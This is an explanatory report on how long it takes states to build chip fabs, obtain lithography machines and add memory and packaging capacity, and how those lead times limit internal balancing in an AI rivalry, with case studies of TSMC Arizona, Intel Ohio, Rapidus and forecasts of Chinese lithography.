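# How long it takes to build chip fabs, computing clusters and AI talent, and how far this limits internal balancing

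## What is internal balancing, and why would construction time limit it?

Internal balancing is a state's attempt to answer a rival's power by building up its own economic, technical and military strength. External balancing means forming or strengthening alliances for the same purpose. Both terms come from balance-of-power theory in international relations, which concerns how states respond when one of them grows strong enough to threaten the rest. A state that fears a rival's lead in artificial intelligence can look for partners who already have the technology, or it can build up its own, which takes chip factories, the machines that fill them, electric power and trained people. Some of these take many years to obtain, while AI systems improve from month to month. Whether the state can still balance internally depends on how long each of these takes and which delays money can shorten.

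### Why states balance

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from anarchy, by which he means that no government stands above states to enforce their agreements or rescue the losers, so each state has to look after itself. Since a state's safety depends on its strength compared with that of others, a rival's gain is a danger even if the rival has shown no hostile intent. The theory does not assume that leaders are wise or aggressive. Waltz borrows from the economics of firms, where firms copy their successful competitors or lose ground. He therefore expected the major powers to end up with similar weapons.

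*Structural Realism after the Cold War* (Waltz, 2000) still divides balancing into a state's own efforts and its alliances. Waltz had always considered a state's own efforts more reliable. An ally may stay out of the war, let others pay for the common defence or change sides, and a government has to guess beforehand whether any of this will happen and how firmly the opposing coalition will hold together. By contrast, it can count and command its own factories and divisions. This is partly why Waltz thought a world of two superpowers, which balance mostly through their own efforts, was more stable than one of several great powers that need each other.

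But a state's own efforts are more reliable only if they produce results in time, and Waltz's theory doesn't cover timing. He wrote that realist theory is "better at saying what will happen than in saying when it will ..." (quoted in Brooks and Wohlforth, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*, 2016). This omission matters little as long as states can turn money and political will into capability fast enough. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) finds that scholars throughout the literature on rising powers assumed they could, taking it for granted that a state with a reason to copy its rival's weapons would succeed.

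### The case that conversion has slowed

Two historical cases gave the assumption some support. In 1905 the Japanese navy sailed mostly British-built warships, but by 1912–13 Japan was commissioning two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Germany had no significant aircraft industry in the early 1930s and was at the forefront of aviation three years later. Gilli and Gilli recount both cases but think they are misleading guides to the present.

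Brooks and Wohlforth had reached a similar view when they asked how soon China could become a second superpower. In 2014 China lacked the technical capacity to turn its wealth into top-end weapons, although its GDP, at roughly 60 percent of America's, looked large enough to start a bid for superpower status. The Soviet Union had made its bid with about half of American GDP. China's new spending on science had not yet closed the technical gap. It awarded about 31,400 doctorates in science and engineering a year, nearly as many as the United States, but its receipts from royalties and licences, a rough measure of foreign demand for its technology, were below $1 billion, against $105 billion for the United States.

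Weapons had also become slower to make, for every country. Aerospace projects took around five years to develop in the 1960s and around ten in the 1990s. By the 2010s a combat aircraft needed 15 to 20 years from research to production, and a military satellite about twenty. Britain, with long experience and direct American help, expected to spend up to seventeen years on the successor to its Trident submarines. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore concluded that a "massive lag" separates any incentive to balance the United States from the ability to do it. In the European system that gave rise to balance-of-power theory, rivals were at about the same technical level and could turn resources into first-rate forces comparatively fast. Brooks and Wohlforth expected the barriers to last for decades, and they did not think alliances would overcome them, because such capabilities need an integrated organisation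 that only a single state can provide.

Money may buy less speed than before because weapons have become more complex. Gilli and Gilli argue that copying beats inventing only if the copier can acquire the means of production fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads. Growing complexity has made both less likely. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Any part may interfere with any other, and teams learn to prevent this through years of testing and failing together. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't get from documents.

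A stolen blueprint may therefore be of little use. The Walker spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets could build. Even the original maker can lose the ability to make something. When the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it could no longer produce a material in them codenamed Fogbank. Few records of the process survived from the 1980s, and almost all the experienced staff had gone. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

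The main test in Gilli and Gilli compares two attempts to copy a rival's weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although the head of its navy had obstructed research on the turbines such ships needed. China set out in the late 1990s to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, and had far better access to its rival's technology than Germany had. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. It obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, it had Russian and Israeli help with earlier aircraft, and it spent about $22 billion on a combat engine between 2010 and 2015. After twenty years its fighter, the J-20, was in service with stopgap engines, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the F-22. The F-22 had also taken about twenty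 years, so copying saved China almost no time.

These two cases cannot show how much of the delay came from the greater complexity of China's weapon and how much from China's weaker starting position. Germany was behind in warships in 1906, but it had Krupp's steel and a superior chemical industry, and it used both. China in the late 1990s had only ever built combat aircraft to Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. The distinction matters because a state can make up a poor starting position, whereas complexity keeps growing. Both articles also describe China as it was about a decade ago. Lind (2024) holds in *Back to Bipolarity* that China's rise has already transformed the balance of power, a change that Brooks and Wohlforth had expected to be decades away.

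### The latecomer's advantage

An older argument suggests that latecomers grow faster. In his essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialise late tend to do it differently because they are late, and that one difference is faster growth. A latecomer can install machinery that the pioneers took decades to perfect and skip the stages in between. Gerschenkron therefore considered it only half true that, as Marx had written, the industrially advanced country shows the less developed one its future.

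Applied to armaments, the argument is that copying has three advantages, which Gilli and Gilli set out fairly before criticizing the argument. The copier saves the cost of the original research. It avoids the innovator's mistakes, including projects that turn out to be technically impossible. It can also spend what it has saved on improving the product, perhaps until it overtakes the innovator.

Chinese strategists have accepted this reasoning. Absorbing foreign technology accounts for most of the current capabilities of China's armed forces, according to *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), an assessment by MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the US government. The assessment also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies among the strategy's limits.

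The latecomer's advantage still exists, but it varies with the product. Brooks and Wohlforth observe that China advanced most consistently in missiles, where there is relatively little to learn by trial and error. It struggled with jet engines, where very high spending had not yet produced a competitive engine. The size of the advantage depends on how much of the knowledge behind a technology a newcomer can get by reading, buying or hiring, and how much it has to learn through years of making inferior versions.

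AI researchers publish many of their methods, and some companies release trained models for anyone to download, so a latecomer can get this part of the technology quickly. Advanced chips seem much more like jet engines, which are hard to copy. But a latecomer with mediocre chips can make up for the shortfall by using more of them, although this takes more electricity and the chips are hard to make work together. Fighters don't offer this advantage, because a stealth aircraft with three loose screws can show up on radar, and adding a second aircraft with the same fault does not help.

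### What a state has to build

Arming in AI largely means acquiring compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. States and companies buy it as AI accelerators, which are chips designed for that work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, is no longer the newest accelerator but remains a common yardstick. Tracing its path from bare silicon to a data centre introduces most of the industry's terms.

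Chips are made on wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. A wafer typically spends some months in a fab, a factory where machines deposit, pattern and etch one thin layer after another. In the patterning step, called lithography, a machine prints the circuit by projecting light from a master pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light for their finest layers, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it.

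Finer printing fits more transistors on a chip, and an H100 has 80 billion. Chipmakers call each generation of their technology a process node and give it a name such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm. The nanometres once referred to a real dimension and are now little more than a label, but a smaller number still means denser transistors, which generally do more work per watt. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5 nm process.

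An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and only about sixty fit on a wafer. Some of the sixty will not work. Yield is the share that do. In the simplest model defects fall on the wafer at random, and the chance that a chip escapes all of them is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. With an area of 8.14 and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 44 percent, or 27 good chips from the wafer. At 0.2 defects it is about 20 percent, or 12 chips. Real yields on such large chips can be better than the formula suggests, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. But two fabs with identical machines and the same supply of wafers can still differ by a factor of two in what they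 ship, and much of the difference comes down to practice. This is tacit knowledge again, in a form that one can count.

To make an accelerator, a plant takes a finished processor chip from another fab and mounts it beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory chips are stacked so that data can reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. HBM has its own fabs and a small group of suppliers, so a country can have plenty of processors and still be unable to finish its accelerators.

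The finished H100 usually goes into a server with seven others. Fast network links join the servers into a computing cluster, in which many accelerators in one or more data centres work on the same task. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs up to 70 megawatts for the accelerators, plus power for the other electronics and the cooling.

Countries and companies own different chips, so analysts often convert their holdings into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated processing power. For example, 100,000 chips rated at 40 percent of an H100 count as 40,000 H100-equivalents. This unit can overstate what weak chips can do, because the rating leaves out memory speed, losses from linking more chips together, and software quality.

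This path also requires process engineers to track down defects, technicians to keep the lithography machines running, builders and electricians for the data centre, and researchers who know how to use the cluster. A state may have everything else it needs and still find that it lacks experience, as the United States did with Fogbank.

### Three kinds of lead time

Lead time is the time from the decision to acquire something until it works at useful scale. People use the term for three very different situations.

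The mildest case is a queue, where the product exists, its maker is willing to sell, and the buyer waits for delivery, as a cloud company does when it orders accelerators. Japan's navy of 1905 depended on ships ordered this way from British yards. The wait may last months, or years for scarce equipment, and a buyer can often shorten it by paying more or ordering early.

Building a plant with bought equipment takes longer, because much of the work has to happen in sequence. A fab needs its shell before its clean room, and its clean room before most of its machines. Engineers can start the trial production that raises the yield only once the machines are in place. The longest chain of such steps, called the critical path, sets the earliest finishing date, and spending money on anything outside it does not bring that date forward. The builder can forecast the date with some confidence, since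 others have built similar plants with the same suppliers. When Imperial Germany's turbines lagged, its navy took a similar course by arranging for a British company to open a turbine works in Germany.

Creating an industry whose products no one will sell you is far more uncertain. The state now has to make the machines that make the chips, and perhaps the lenses and light sources inside those machines. Each requires its own tacit knowledge, and no supplier's engineers will help with the installation. Some steps on the critical path are discoveries, which no one can schedule. Gilli and Gilli cite an anonymous source who said that in 2018 the engineers on China's advanced jet engine still had not found the main cause of its problems. Extra money helps here because it pays for several attempts at once, but it cannot replace the years of production in which a workforce learns.

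Which of these delays a state faces depends on the seller as well as on the technology. The Soviet Union could not make quiet propellers from stolen information alone, but in the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it suitable milling equipment in breach of Western export controls. It then only had to wait for the equipment to be delivered and installed. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods, software or services to given countries or firms, are meant to block such purchases, so that the buyer has to wait until its own industry can make the equipment. A Taiwanese chipmaker can order an EUV machine from ASML and wait its turn, but a Chinese chipmaker has to wait until someone in China learns to build one, because ASML cannot get a licence to export to it.

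## How long does it take to build a leading-edge chip fab?

A chipmaker that can buy every machine it needs still takes three to five years to build a leading-edge fab and bring it up to full production. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building the fab takes two to three years and the ramp, in which engineers raise the yield and the number of wafers, takes one or two more. He was answering an analyst's question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips, and TSMC, as the market leader, has an interest in telling newcomers that there are no shortcuts. But TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about as long as he said, and few builders have as much money or experience as TSMC.

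Other published figures for building a fab range from 12 months to seven years, mostly because they cover periods with different start and end points.

### The stages and their order

Work begins with a site, a design and permits. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a modern fab can use five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, and it has to stand well away from major roads, railways and airports because its machines are so sensitive to vibration. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, estimates that permits and design take 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 months in the United States. An American fab that needed a full federal environmental impact statement could wait far longer. CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* notes that these statements took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018. Congress has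 since exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessment.

Exyte takes about 13 months in Taiwan, and 24 in Europe or the United States, to build a fab's shell and its clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers. A large fab needs 83,000 tons of steel and 30 to 40 million hours of labour, according to a Semiconductor Digest report on a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz. That much labour is equivalent to 7,500 to 10,000 people working full time for two years.

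Then about 2,000 machines arrive. Each needs around 50 connections for power, gases, water and chemicals, so fitters have to make about 100,000 in total. A single EUV lithography machine fills 40 freight containers. Judging by TSMC's fabs in Arizona, installing the machines and reaching volume production takes one to two years.

Qualification takes up much of that time. Engineers run trial wafers and adjust hundreds of steps until the chips meet their specification, and customers then test their own designs on the new line. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025), which draws on reporting by Nikkei, gives a figure of up to a year for qualification and the first part of the production ramp once the machines are installed. The work is slow partly because a wafer spends months in the fab, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to see the effect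 on a finished chip. Tests on half-finished wafers give some warning. The yield usually keeps rising for a year or more after the fab starts selling chips.

Some of these stages can overlap. Builders can start on the foundations while officials are still considering later permits, so the McKinsey Global Institute finds that permits add only a few months. Chipmakers order machines long before they have a building to put them in. Wei said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers now begin working with the company at least two to three years before they need the chips. A delay in any of the other steps delays the whole fab. A wafer can't get through a line that lacks even one type of machine, so full trial production has to wait until the line is nearly complete.

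### What the published figures count

People most often quote Exyte's totals: 19 months in Taiwan, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown. For every region, Exyte assumes construction begins at the earliest point in its range for permits and design, so the totals depend on either quick approval or substantial overlap between those stages and construction.

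Exyte's endpoint is less clear. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* counts the time to handover, when the builder gives the finished facility to the chipmaker. Semiconductor Digest, reporting the talk, counts the time until wafer production can start. Neither includes the production ramp-up.

VerWey's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines build time more clearly, as the time from the start of construction to the start of production. The average for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 was 682 days, or about 22 months, excluding permits and planning. The sample covers all types of chips, and many of the fabs were much simpler than today's leading-edge ones.

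| Region | Exyte: permits and design (months) | Exyte: construction (months) | Exyte: total (months) | VerWey: construction start to production (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| South-East Asia | 7–15 | 16 | 23 | 26 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 24 | 34 | 23 |
| United States | 14–20 | 24 | 38 | 24 |

VerWey's and Exyte's regions do not match exactly. VerWey groups Europe with the Middle East, and the United States with the rest of the Americas. Exyte's South-East Asia covers only Singapore and Malaysia.

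VerWey's figure for Taiwan excludes permits but is still longer than Exyte's total. VerWey averages over thirty years, whereas Exyte describes how fast an experienced builder works now. The McKinsey Global Institute's estimate is closer to Exyte's, at 12 to 16 months from the start of construction to initial production in China and Taiwan, but its model fab makes 28 nm chips, a technology well over a decade old. The 19 months covers, at most, the time a Taiwanese company needs to produce its first wafers.

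According to VerWey, American fabs took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. In China the number of projects rose from 14 to 95, and the time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey recommends faster permitting, but he counts from the start of construction, so permits obtained before then can't explain why American construction slowed. Practice is a better explanation. Taiwanese crews build round the clock, and Blaschitz says their drawings leave out half of what a Western contractor would need, because they do the same job every day. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* found that the United States had gone more than twenty years without large-scale fab construction and had few builders who knew how to do it.

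Between 1990 and 2020, China built 32 fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, more than the rest of the world combined, and took 655 days on average to build each one. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the advanced ones, so China's construction speed is little evidence of how well its own companies can run fabs. But it does suggest that construction is not what holds China back.

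### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the best-documented case of a leading chipmaker starting again in another country. TSMC announced it in May 2020. Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab* dates the start of construction to April 2021, the completed structure to July 2022 and the first equipment to December 2022. High-volume production of 4 nm chips began in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and three and a half after construction began. Exyte's figure of 38 months for the United States, counted from the announcement, would have ended in July 2023.

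TSMC originally planned full production for 2024, then moved the date to 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that the company could not find enough skilled people to install the advanced equipment, that workers struggled with safety and management problems, and that TSMC reached an accord with the construction unions only in late 2023. The company later made up part of the delay. Yield also caught up quickly, and by January 2026 Wei described the defect density as almost equal to Taiwan's.

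Copying a process it already ran in Taiwan helped TSMC build its Arizona fab, but it also meant that the fab was no longer at the leading edge when it opened. TSMC had been making 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022, and it began making 2 nm chips there a year after the Arizona fab reached volume production.

TSMC raised the last steel beam of the second fab in February 2024, and TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025) reported the building complete in April 2025. It then stood without production equipment for more than a year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected TSMC to start moving the machines in during the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC delayed production from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry, as Focus Taiwan reported. In October 2026 TSMC was installing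 the machines and aiming for production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call.

Whether this is faster depends on the starting point. The second fab will take over two years to go from finished building to volume production, much like the first. Going from the first machines to volume production should take about one year, compared with two for the first fab, which the shortage of skilled installers had hurt most at this stage. The long wait between the finished building and the first machines was probably partly a choice, since Wei says the schedule depends mostly on the market and on what customers want.

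By early December 2026, TSMC's Arizona site still had only one fab in volume production, six and a half years after the company announced the project. Planned investment in the site was $265 billion. TSMC expects to move machines into the third fab in September 2027 and to make 2 nm chips there in volume by the end of the decade. The fourth was in site preparation in July. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that the company broke ground on a fifth on 4 December and gave no production date.

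TSMC builds much faster at home in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) gives the first half of 2028 as the start of production. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, well under Wei's minimum. TSMC may have begun preparing the site before the announcement, and it already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan, with suppliers nearby and staff who know the process. The company is also converting 5 nm equipment there to make 3 nm chips, which is even faster but reduces its capacity to make 5 nm chips.

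### Intel in Ohio and Rapidus in Japan

Intel's Ohio project shows how much longer a fab can take when the builder loses its reason to hurry. Intel announced two fabs there in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* reported that the date had slipped to late 2026. In February 2025 Intel moved the opening of the first fab to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match its spending to demand. Intel had decades of experience and could buy any machine on the market, but it lacked enough cash and customers. A government frightened of a rival could have supplied both, so the project is weaker evidence about how fast a determined state could build than about whether subsidies and an announcement guarantee a fab. They do not, because a company has to commit billions of dollars years before it sells a chip.

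Rapidus's situation is closer to that of a state trying to balance internally. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in August 2022, and most of its funding has been public money. Japan had fallen many generations behind in processors, so Rapidus licensed a 2 nm process from IBM and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. It broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and showed working test transistors in July 2025. At that point, it was aiming for mass production in 2027.

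Rapidus went from bare ground to a working 2 nm transistor in twenty-two months, which is very fast, but making a test transistor is much easier than making a wafer full of saleable chips. IBM developed the process in a research laboratory and does not mass-produce chips itself, so Rapidus had no mature production line to copy, as TSMC's Arizona fab did from Taiwan. Rapidus has to find out for itself why its chips fail. If it reaches mass production in 2027, it will have taken about five years from its founding. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and ramp it up, so Rapidus would be at the short end of that range.

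### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, the step that mounts the memory beside the processor, were both scarce in 2026. The memory shortage is a good test of how quickly high prices bring new supply.

HBM competes with the memory in phones and PCs for wafers and clean-room space. In April 2026 Wei saw weaker demand for cheaper phones and PCs because memory had become so expensive. In July he joked that he envied a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's own margin was about 68 percent, which is also very high. Such high margins in memory give every memory maker a reason to expand.

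But a memory fab, much like a processor fab, needs a clean room, hundreds of machines, a qualified process and a yield ramp. Christian Dieseldorff, an analyst at the industry association SEMI, estimates that it takes 1.5 to 2 years to get from the start of construction to volume production. He told LaPedus, in *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?*, that a company that needed output in 2027 had to start building in 2025. SEMI's list of projects for that year included memory fabs by Micron in New York and SK Hynix in South Korea. A company that waited to see 2026 prices before deciding to build could expect little output from a new fab before 2028.

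Until then, manufacturers can increase output from their existing lines or switch them from one kind of memory to another, which gives one group of customers more supply but leaves less for another. In July, TSMC still saw that rising component prices and an uncertain economy were putting pressure on consumer and other price-sensitive markets.

Packaging capacity was so tight by July that, in Wei's words, "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing method from Intel because TSMC can sell another processor for every accelerator that someone else packages. Packaging plants have delays like those of fabs because they also need clean rooms, special machines and their own work to improve yields. For example, large packages warp under heat and mechanical stress, and a failed package can waste good processors and memory. In April 2026 TSMC was building a pilot line for a new packaging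 method and expected production a couple of years later. In January 2026 it was still applying for a permit for its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona, over a year after its first fab there reached volume production.

### How fast a rich state can add capacity

The time needed depends mainly on who builds the fab and where. A state whose own company already makes leading-edge chips can add another fab in about two years, as Taiwan is doing in Tainan. A state that attracts such a company from abroad should expect the first fab to take four to five years. Later fabs would follow every two or three years if the company kept to Arizona's schedule, though it could start several at once. A state that also has to create the company needs at least five years, and no state has yet done this at 2 nm.

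Higher spending seems to increase the number of fabs more than it speeds up each one. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and plans to spend $60 to $64 billion in 2026. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way around the world and is bringing dates forward wherever it can, which saved a few quarters at the second Arizona fab. Even so, Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2027, because most of what the company is building will not produce anything before then.

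If a government signed an agreement with TSMC in December 2026 and the project moved at the pace of the first Arizona fab, volume production would begin in mid-2031. The chips would probably be at least one generation behind those TSMC was then making in Taiwan.

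## How long does it take to get lithography machines, or to replace a supplier that will not sell them?

A chipmaker with permission to buy from ASML waits roughly one to two years for a machine, and in late 2026 the queue was getting longer. A country that has to develop its own EUV machine will probably need more than ten years from its first prototype, judging by ASML's history. China finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. It is further along with an older type, immersion DUV, which it began building in small numbers in 2026.

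### How long a buyer waits

ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, but only a small share were EUV machines. On the company's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst put the year's deliveries of standard EUV machines at about 56 and the backlog at about 114, or two years' output, according to a summary by the investment research firm Dolphin Research. Most of the orders ASML took in the last quarter of 2025 were for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Part of the wait is due to customers whose clean rooms are not ready.

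ASML cannot speed up much on its own. It makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine in-house, as VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reports, and buys the rest. heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes the company's gradual growth largely to its dependence on suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. Even so, ASML has told investors that it will have capacity for more than 80 EUV machines in 2027, according to Investing.com's *Are ASML capacity fears overdone?*

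In October 2026, ASML was reported to be planning to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). It still expected to fall short of demand in both years (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026), and customers were trying to place orders for as late as 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). A wait of one or two years need not delay a new fab, because construction takes at least as long, but a wait until 2030 would.

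### How an EUV machine works

Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern with one exposure is about

line width = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process and is around 0.3 in good production. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nm. The immersion type has a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives lines of about 43 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with an NA of 0.33 it gives lines of about 12 nm.

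The finest lines on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. An immersion DUV machine can print them only by multipatterning, or exposing the same layer several times. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7 nm chips by multipatterning on immersion machines it bought from ASML.

ASML's machine makes EUV light, which no ordinary lamp gives off, by firing a laser at falling drops of molten tin, each 30 micrometres across. The laser hits 50,000 drops a second, or 60,000 in what ASML describes as its latest commercial sources. Each drop becomes a plasma at around 200,000 degrees Celsius and emits a flash of EUV light.

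Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses with mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss builds each mirror from more than 100 precisely engineered layers, but a mirror still reflects only about 70 percent of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent of the light is left (0.7^10), so the source has to be very powerful. With a weak source, each exposure takes longer, and a machine that costs more than $200 million exposes too few wafers to pay for itself. ASML's current machines expose about 220 wafers an hour, according to IO+, a Dutch technology news site.

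During an exposure, one moving table, or stage, carries the mask that holds the circuit pattern and another carries the wafer. The stages have to move in step while the light sweeps across, and every layer has to line up with those beneath it. Engineers call the misalignment between layers overlay, and on ASML's best immersion machine it is 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Overlay matters even more in multipatterning, where several exposures have to interlock to form a single set of lines, so a machine that makes good 28 nm chips may make poor 7 nm ones.

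A country that replaced only ASML would still depend on Japan for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and for coater tracks, the machines that spread, bake and develop it. Tokyo Electron has about 90 percent of the world market for tracks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Four Japanese companies sell most of the resist for 193 nm machines.

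### Why EUV took more than twenty years

The idea of EUV lithography dates from the 1980s, when few people believed in it. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented an early image in 1986, his audience seemed to doubt he had made it. Commercial development began in 1997, when EUV LLC, a consortium led by Intel, took over funding of the EUV programme at the US Department of Energy's laboratories after the department stopped paying for it. The consortium aimed to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004, but by then it had only an engineering prototype, and it closed with many problems unsolved.

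ASML had joined in 1999. It shipped demonstration machines to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and the New York centre made the first EUV test chips in 2008. ASML shipped a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and a production machine in 2013. Samsung and TSMC did not begin selling chips made with EUV until 2019, and TSMC's 5 nm chips followed in 2020.

Much of the delay arose because several inventions had to be ready together. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the masks and the vacuum environment each needed around ten years of research and gradual improvement. The light source was the last big obstacle. It produced one watt in the 2010 machine, and by 2018 ASML was using 250-watt sources, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed the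 source, to speed up its development.

A lack of money and urgency also slowed EUV. Chip sales fell by 32 percent after the dot-com crash of 2001, and engineers kept finding ways to make finer chips with DUV, so the industry could put off EUV. Canon gave up on it in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML ran short of cash and in 2012 turned to its biggest customers, who committed $6 billion, two-thirds of it from Intel.

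Japan's experience shows that one good component is of little use on its own. Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of light sources, demonstrated a 330-watt EUV source, more powerful than those ASML was using in 2018. By then no Japanese company was building the rest of the machine, and ASML owned Gigaphoton's main competitor. *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025) reports that Gigaphoton could not find a market for its source, closed its development site in 2022 and gave the laser to a university.

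### A forecast from ASML's history

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the online publication The Substrate, uses this history to estimate when China will catch up. It forecasts when two kinds of Chinese machine will be in large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. A working prototype does not count.

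The forecasters used two methods. For the industry-level method, they measured how long the technology took to mature worldwide and added that to the date China started. For the product-level method, they matched China's best machine to an old ASML machine and added the time ASML took to get from that machine to the goal. Each method gives an early and a late date, depending on which events the forecasters chose.

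| Machine and method | Interval in the ASML record | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry, early | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 30 years | Founding of SMEE (2002) | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, industry, late | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine (2011) | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product, early | 2007 machine to first 7 nm-capable machine (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng prototype (2025) | 2033 |
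| Immersion DUV, product, late | 2007 machine to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 11 years | Yuliangsheng prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 23 years | Made in China 2025 plan (2015) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 23 years | Huawei's entry into chip equipment (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 12 years | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
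| EUV, product, late | 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 14 years | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) is China's oldest lithography company. Yuliangsheng is a newer one with ties to Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of China's chip effort. The forecasters take the midpoint of each range as their median, which gives about 2035 for immersion DUV by either method, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV, depending on the method. They offer these dates as starting points, to adjust for differences between China's position and ASML's.

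### How much one company's history can tell

The two methods agree well for immersion DUV, but both end with the same events at TSMC, so both will be wrong if TSMC's timetable is a poor guide to China's. TSMC had to develop a 7 nm process before it could sell 7 nm chips, whereas SMIC already has one running on ASML's machines and can try a Chinese machine on a single layer and compare the results. This favours 2033 over 2036.

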